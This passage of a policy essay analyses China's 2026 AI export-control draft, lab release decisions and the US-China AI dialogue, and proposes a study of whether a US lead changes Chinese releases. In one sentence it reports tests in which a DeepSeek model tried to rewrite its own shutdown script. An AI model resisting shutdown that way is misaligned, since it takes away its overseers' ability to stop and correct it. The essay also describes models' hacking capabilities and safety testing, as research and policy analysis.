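The Commerce Ministry's draft appeared three months later and was much milder for open models than the leak had suggested. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies are barred from exporting or need a licence to export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December.

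A large model falls under the draft if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that the ranking can be based on performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

The limit on training would probably catch few efficient Chinese models. V4.1 Flash, for example, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so to reach the limit DeepSeek would have needed

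10²⁶ / (6 × 16 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁵ tokens

This is a thousand trillion tokens, while labs typically use tens of trillions. The rule doesn't count later training by trial and error, which can also take a lot of computing. The other two tests would cover more models. Kimi K3 has over two trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on one well-known index when it was released.

The ranking test bears on Zakaria's question because it depends on how China compares with its competitors. If American companies pulled two or three generations ahead and filled the top ten, fewer Chinese models would be in it, and the draft would control fewer of them. This would be a small, automatic version of what Ottinger predicted. The draft would still control the largest models, though, because they exceed two trillion parameters.

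Even a model that meets one of the tests could easily go abroad. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV promised automatic licensing for open-source releases, which the account described as "immediate reporting and export". If so, officials would learn about an open release but would not delay it.

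The exemptions fit poorly with one of the ministry's reasons for the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted to prevent misuse, and gave the example of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. But a foreign hacker would most likely download an open model or use one online, and the draft makes both easy. The draft does more to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese labs or licensing their secrets. The consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu told Reuters that Beijing seemed to want to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

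Brand and Lambert likewise found the alarm about the draft overblown, and reported the view that it was mainly aimed at deals like the sale of the start-up Manus to an American company, which Beijing blocked in April. They also reported the worry that the government would now have a framework it could tighten later. Both views could be right, since a ministry could later start reviewing applications for an automatic licence.

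The draft would also ban companies from exporting large models they had trained on what China calls "core data", or AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. These bans depend on training data and purpose, so they would not obviously cover a general model from Moonshot that happened to be very good at hacking.

### A six-day clearance

One part of the October package is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring ownership of certain technologies abroad, licensing them for use there or letting a foreigner take control of them. According to the CCTV-linked account, by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas.

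Six days is much shorter than the three to six months labs waited in 2023. But *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the clearance mostly confirmed what the company was already doing. The registration also concerns who controls the technology, and the account mentioned no test of what the models can do.

The account didn't name Moonshot, which opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day and published the weights later. The delay in publishing the weights could just as easily have come from the new paperwork as from worry about hacking.

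The rules seem to have softened as officials talked to companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a July proposal to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. In October the CCTV-linked account listed making chips overseas among the activities with automatic licensing. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the account that some of the AI controls had changed since the first draft and the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The generative AI rules changed in much the same way in 2023.

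### What Chinese labs test for

Sheehan said in July that Chinese frontier labs test for extreme risks far less than American ones, and with less skill. Some testing happens "in small pockets", but China has no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute that has spent years learning how to do it. This could lead Chinese labs to release models quickly however large the US lead is, because a lab that doesn't check whether its model can break into a bank's systems won't delay a release over that risk.

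The authorities' common safety test, DeepSeek's December policy and Moonshot's cuts to hacking data show that labs and regulators have started to do more. But even after Moonshot's cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British institute's hacking tests. Moonshot may have tested the model and judged the remaining risk acceptable, or it may never have measured the cuts' effect. In early December, DeepSeek's policy was only days old, and no major release had yet gone through it. I think Sheehan's judgement still holds, although Chinese labs now make more of an effort than they did in July.

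Outside test results don't always come out before a model's weights do. British and American testers published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came on 8 December, after the weights were out. Outside assessments can also differ. RANE described GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, while the British institute found it about as good at hacking as much weaker American models. Finding a flaw and carrying out an attack are different skills, and an official who read only one of these assessments would reach a very different view of whether to worry than one who read only the other.

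### The summits and the dialogue

Trump and Xi met twice in 2026 and discussed AI both times. At their Beijing summit in May, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who thought such talks would give Washington a better idea of China's progress and weaknesses. In September, negotiators from both countries also discussed AI at trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called these exchanges candid and constructive.

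Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't specifically about machines that surpass humans. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Xi accepted the term. But the Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its English statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one.

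Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. They set no limits on models and require no tests before release. They differ slightly on the date of the next exchange. The White House promised it by November, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported, while the Chinese government promised it in November. There seems to be no public report that it had taken place by early December, though officials could have met without announcing it.

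The summit had no visible effect on releases. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro four weeks later. The Commerce Ministry proposed its export rules three weeks after the summit, but officials had been discussing such rules since at least July. The incident channel could help the two governments stay calm after an attack that used an open Chinese model, but the weights would already be public by then.

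The dialogue could still affect Chinese releases indirectly. Sheehan suggested that the United States could share methods for detecting dangerous abilities, as long as they didn't help China build those abilities. If the CAC learned to recognise a Mythos-level model before release, a staged release would become more likely, because officials would have evidence to act on. Both governments want to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists, but Sheehan expected little agreement on open weights, because large Chinese companies depend on open releases much more than large American ones do.

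### Did releases follow the gap?

If a wide US lead makes China release models more freely, Chinese labs should have released them fastest, and officials should have been most relaxed, in the spring and early autumn, when the lead was widest.

| Period | How the gap looked | What labs did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early July | Wide | Released GLM-5.2 openly | Discussed limits on top models, including open ones |
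| Mid-July to August | Narrower | Delayed Kimi K3's weights by a week or two | Praised open source, and required malicious-code safeguards at MiniMax |
| September to 22 October | Wide again | Released V4.1 Flash openly at once | Drafted export rules that hardly affect open releases |
| From 23 October | Narrower again | Released Kimi K3.1 Pro in steps, with less hacking data | Took comments on the draft |

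The labs' behaviour fits the prediction surprisingly well, but mostly because of how the comparison is made. Labs published at once when China looked far behind and waited a little when it had nearly caught up. The gap narrows when a Chinese lab releases a strong model, so strong models always come out when the gap looks narrow, and labs have good reason to be more careful with a strong model however good the American models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been released in the same way if OpenAI and Anthropic had been two years ahead.

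Officials' actions don't fit it as well. In the spring and early summer, when the Americans seemed to be pulling away, officials discussed closing off China's best models. They may have been copying Washington, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, though Reuters reported that the talks had already gone on for months. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Beijing as loosening control when it feels behind. The mild October draft fits that pattern, because it came after a long stretch in which Chinese labs had released only small models. Lobbying by the companies, for which the lawyers' account gives direct evidence, would explain the draft just as well.

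The events of 2026 are better explained by labs releasing as fast as they can, and a government that has not yet decided to stop them, than by the American lead. But the widest gap of the year was probably around one clear generation, and Beijing may behave quite differently if the gap reaches two or three. The tables above also include only released models, so they would look the same if the Chinese government had taken a dangerous model for itself this year, as in the state-held scenario.

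## What evidence would tell the two readings apart

Every Chinese release of 2026 came while the United States was between a few months and one clear generation ahead. To learn how Beijing would act if the US lead were two or three generations, we would need to compare how it handles equally dangerous models under a small lead and a large one. A large lead has not happened yet, but researchers can decide now what to look for.

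### Three hypotheses

Zakaria's two possibilities give three hypotheses, because a China that keeps to its own pace could either ignore the lead or slow down in response to it.

If a larger US lead speeds release, Chinese regulators should clear models of a given ability in less time as the lead grows, or let the public use them at an earlier stage. The regulators should also mention existing American releases in their working papers. If the lead doubled and equally capable models waited just as long, that would count against the hypothesis. A lab rushing out a model without telling the regulator would not support it, because the government would not have chosen to speed up the release.

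If a larger US lead slows Chinese releases, then as the lead grows, reviews should get longer, or officials should add steps between the first ministries getting a model and the public getting it. Longer reviews alone would not show this, because models also become more dangerous over time and need more checking whatever the lead, so the delay has to grow for models of the same ability. If reviews shrank from six months to four as the US pulled ahead, that would count against the hypothesis, unless the testers had become faster.

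The lead may also make no difference. Sheehan expects each government to reduce AI risks because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other one does. If that holds for releases, the length of a review should depend on how dangerous the model is and how good the testers are, not on the size of the gap. If reviews repeatedly became shorter or longer as the gap grew, that would count against this hypothesis. It is the hardest one to confirm because a handful of cases can't rule out a small effect, so a researcher should say beforehand what counts as small (under a month, for example). A large lead could also make the security services more cautious and the economic ministries more eager to release, and these effects could cancel out.

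### Which signs to watch

| Sign | If a larger lead speeds release | If it slows release | If it makes no difference | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from finished training to release | Fewer | More | The same for equally capable models | Yes, strongly |
| Order of access | The public gets the model soon after the ministries, or together with them | More groups come before the public | The same order | Yes |
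| Open or closed weights | More open | More closed | No change | Weakly, because labs often choose for commercial reasons |
| Checks dropped or added | Officials drop or shorten checks | Officials add checks | Checks depend on what the model can do | Yes, if officials made the change |
| Officials' stated reasons | The Americans have already released something stronger | China has time, or should learn from American accidents | Risks and benefits inside China | Yes in internal papers, weakly in speeches |
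| Military adoption | Rises | Rises | Rises | No, fits every hypothesis |
| Spending on testing | May rise | May rise | May rise | No, fits every hypothesis |

An army wants better models whether its government is rushing or waiting. More money for testing could pay for longer reviews, or for more testers to do the same work faster.

The time from the end of training to release is the best sign, but outsiders rarely know when training ended. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as Kimi K3 with a lot of further training, so the count could start in July, when K3 came out, or on an unpublished date in the autumn. The day a lab first gives the CAC access to a model would be a better starting point, because officials control the wait from then on.

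An open-weight model can also have two release dates to record, one for access and one for the weights. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were out. The wait was about 12 days, close to Kimi K3's. Moonshot roughly met the deadline it had announced, so a last-minute intervention by a regulator seems unlikely. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's December policy requires separate approvals for online service and for open weights, so each future DeepSeek model will involve two decisions.

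New checks can have causes unrelated to the American lead. DeepSeek published its policy about a week after the safety group Concordia AI reported that one of the company's models had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% with them. The company had probably been preparing the policy for longer than a week, but a researcher who knew only about the American lead could easily attribute the new checks to that lead. The number of checks also matters less than the time they take. The registration that China introduced in October added a step, but DeepSeek and MiniMax completed it within six days.

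Stated reasons are most useful when they name a point of comparison. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin gives the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
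| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, already open | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts moved the model from just above the best open competitor in the table to just below it. This is Ottinger's harm argument, but it compares the model with other open models, so by that standard an American lead in closed models makes little difference. Ottinger would have much better evidence if a Chinese regulator approved a release on the grounds that Fable had caused no trouble.

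### Why the strongest models matter most

All three hypotheses predict that China would release a weak model quickly, so seeing it do so does little to distinguish them. Kimi K3, for example, never hijacked a target in NIST's published tests, so officials could release it within two weeks with little risk. The hypotheses' predictions differ only for a model that officials have reason to fear, so the useful test is the first Chinese Mythos-level model.

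Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level in AISI's tests, but it came out when the American lead was small. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on the day Moonshot announced it, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The release is therefore a baseline for how China handles such models when the lead is small. The baseline is imperfect because AISI's result came nearly five weeks after the weights were released, and Chinese officials may not have known beforehand how good the model was at hacking.

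MiniMax's M4 may be a better baseline, because the company knew what the model could do. According to Ma, MiniMax found that M4 could break modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. M4 also found many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, as Mythos famously did, and it combined flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened those systems before it restricted the public version. An academic quoted by Ma called such restrictions "self-initiated". But Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, which might have described the restrictions that way even if the CAC had insisted on them.

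Within about two months, two Chinese labs treated very capable models differently, though the American lead was similar. Zakaria had said on ChinaTalk that much would depend on which lab built such a model first. A giant such as Alibaba would not want to share its best model with other conglomerates before release, while a smaller lab with less history of rivalry might agree to it. If Moonshot releases the next such model when the United States is two years ahead, and the public can download it within a week, the speed could be due to the American lead or to Moonshot's own approach to release.

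### Four forecasts from July

The ChinaTalk team published probabilities for the three ways of handling a Chinese Mythos:

| Author | Unrestricted release | Staged release | State-held model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider said on the podcast that he and Zhang's other colleagues had all given the state-held model 15%. Their written figures differ but average 15%.

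ChinaTalk's article also gives its authors' reasons. Schneider thought Xi had learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce the necessary breakthroughs itself. Zakaria had raised the estimated odds of an unrestricted release after Kimi K3 appeared without fuss. Ottinger thought private labs were already doing so well that the Party might doubt whether state involvement would help. Zhang pointed to China's history of secret projects and officials' growing talk of prevention, such as a June statement by Zhou Haibing, a vice minister of the National Development and Reform Commission.

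These numbers don't answer Zakaria's question, because each one averages over whatever American lead its author expected. Ottinger's 35% for an unrestricted release fits all three hypotheses. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Ottinger saw a 25% chance of a large lead when the Chinese Mythos arrived:

| Effect of a larger lead | Unrestricted release if the lead is small | Unrestricted release if the lead is large | Overall |
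|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds release | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Makes no difference | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Slows release | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Ottinger said on the podcast that a large lead would make an unrestricted release more likely, which fits the top row, but didn't say by how much. To answer the question, each author would have to give separate forecasts for a small lead, such as six months, and a large one, such as 24 months.

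They would also have to forecast the delay. In ChinaTalk's fictional story of a staged release, GLM 6 is released because the gap with the United States is widening. The lead determines the release date, but the release is staged either way, so an author who fully believed this story would have no reason to change any of the three percentages.

### What could mislead researchers

A lab that needs money has a reason to tell officials that the Americans are pulling ahead, even if the lead isn't what worries it. Ottinger pointed out that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government also has a stake in the AI race. An official paper that mentions the lead might therefore repeat a lab's lobbying. The lead did matter if the argument persuaded officials, but not if they had already decided to help the lab and used the lead as an excuse.

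Other pressures can change at the same time as the lead. In 2022 China's economy weakened just as the gap in AI opened, and either could explain why regulators softened their rules. Legal liability is another such pressure. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of China's Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Labs that build AI agents might therefore test them for longer, whatever the size of the US lead.

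Secret models could badly distort the results. If Beijing withheld its most dangerous models only when the US lead was large, the models it released at those times would be the less dangerous ones, which would come out quickly. A study of public releases would then wrongly suggest that a large lead speeds up releases.

Such a model would be hard to find. According to ChinaTalk's article, nobody has a confident estimate of China's computing power, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how much they are used. People may be harder to hide, because China has few star researchers and they know each other. If several of them stopped publishing and attending conferences, that would be a weak clue, since companies also keep researchers quiet to protect commercial secrets.

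Chinese officials' speeches are a poor guide to what China does. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's public support for open AI with its private fear of a closed American model. Even a warning about American models may mainly concern something else. Martin reports that when the state security minister wrote about AI in September, he first warned that people could use it to spread political rumours and stir up hostility. Sheehan thinks American officials can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but that a proper dialogue often shows whether the other side has really thought about it. The new US-China talks could therefore produce better evidence than speeches if American officials ask how a particular release decision came about.

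Releases also change the gap itself. Suppose the best public Chinese model is nine months behind, and a lab then releases one that is only three months behind. A researcher will record that release at a nine-month gap if they measure the day before it, but at a three-month gap if they measure the day after. It would be better to measure the gap when officials first see the finished model, and to include any other unreleased Chinese models the officials know about.

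Changes in the lead that Chinese releases did not cause are especially useful. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. If other American labs don't make up for the delay, the lead should shrink a little for reasons unrelated to China. The November rule on American chips in foreign data centres should widen the lead, but its effect would be harder to interpret. Moonshot's success may have helped prompt the rule, since the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The rule also gives labs that are short of chips a separate reason to publish weights.

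### How much one case should change our minds

By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis over another after an observation are the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely the observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks a larger American lead is equally likely to speed release in China or to make no difference, and for simplicity ignores the possibility that it slows release. The lead grows to two years, and China then clears a Mythos-level model in two months, where clearance used to take six. The researcher puts the chance of such a quick clearance at 60% if the lead speeds release and 20% if it makes no difference. The quick clearance is therefore three times as likely if the lead speeds release, so the odds that it does rise from even to 3 to 1, or 75%.

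Now suppose the lab was running out of money and had pressed officials to let it start selling. If that pressure made a quick clearance 60% likely even if the US lead had no effect, a quick clearance is equally likely under both hypotheses, and observing one leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

Often the researcher won't know whether there was such pressure. If it is as likely as not, the chance of a quick clearance when the lead makes no difference is halfway between 20% and 60%:

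| Commercial pressure | Chance of a quick clearance if the lead speeds release | Chance if the lead makes no difference | New odds | Probability that the lead speeds release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| As likely as not | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Strong | 60% | 60% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Starting from even odds, it would take two independent cases like the one in the top row to reach 90%, or six like the one in the middle row. China may produce only a few models a year that worry its officials, and cases from the same lab or year are not really independent, so finding out what the lab wanted could be more useful than waiting for another release.

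### A feasible study

A research team could start with a list of every flagship model from the main Chinese labs since 2023. For each one, two people would separately record when training ended or the CAC first got access, who could use the model and in what order, when the weights came out, and which checks officials or the lab had added or dropped. They should not see the size of the American lead while doing this, so that it can't influence their judgement in unclear cases. They would also note how well the model did in outside hacking tests, how much money the lab had, and how China's economy was doing.

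Other members of the team would estimate the lead at each date. The lag in hacking ability is the most relevant measure, and AISI has already published estimates for 2025 and 2026. The team would also need a general index, because officials may react to the rankings they read about in the news. The team would then compare models with similar hacking ability that were released when the size of the lead was different, preferably models from the same lab.

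The dates can show that reviews became shorter, but not why. To find out, the team would have to interview the labs' policy staff, former officials, and lawyers who have joined consultations on the rules. Questions about a specific model would work better than general ones. Interviewers could ask when the CAC first saw the model, what changes officials requested, and whether anyone brought up American models and, if so, whether that was before or after the decision. They shouldn't reveal the hypotheses, because people whose companies profit from quick releases might otherwise give the answer that suits their companies.

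The team could check the interviews against Chinese-language documents. The CAC's journal publishes articles by senior officials, and comparing draft rules with the final versions shows what changed after companies commented. Yablonskaya's monitor would help the team track new rules and court opinions.

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee may have the most useful records. Liu reports that its seven or more members come from management and teams such as security, law and product. The committee's files should show whether a larger American lead had moved a model into a less strict tier of the company's release policy. Outsiders are unlikely to see these files, but if DeepSeek publishes each model's tier, they could compare the tier with how long the company took to release the weights.

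Before the next big release, the team should also write down what it expects under each hypothesis and ask experts for separate forecasts for a small US lead and a large one. At first the study could only describe how China behaves when it is a few months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could be the first model to come out at a clearly wider gap, if the American chip rule delays it by as much as industry insiders think possible. The team could then compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same lab.
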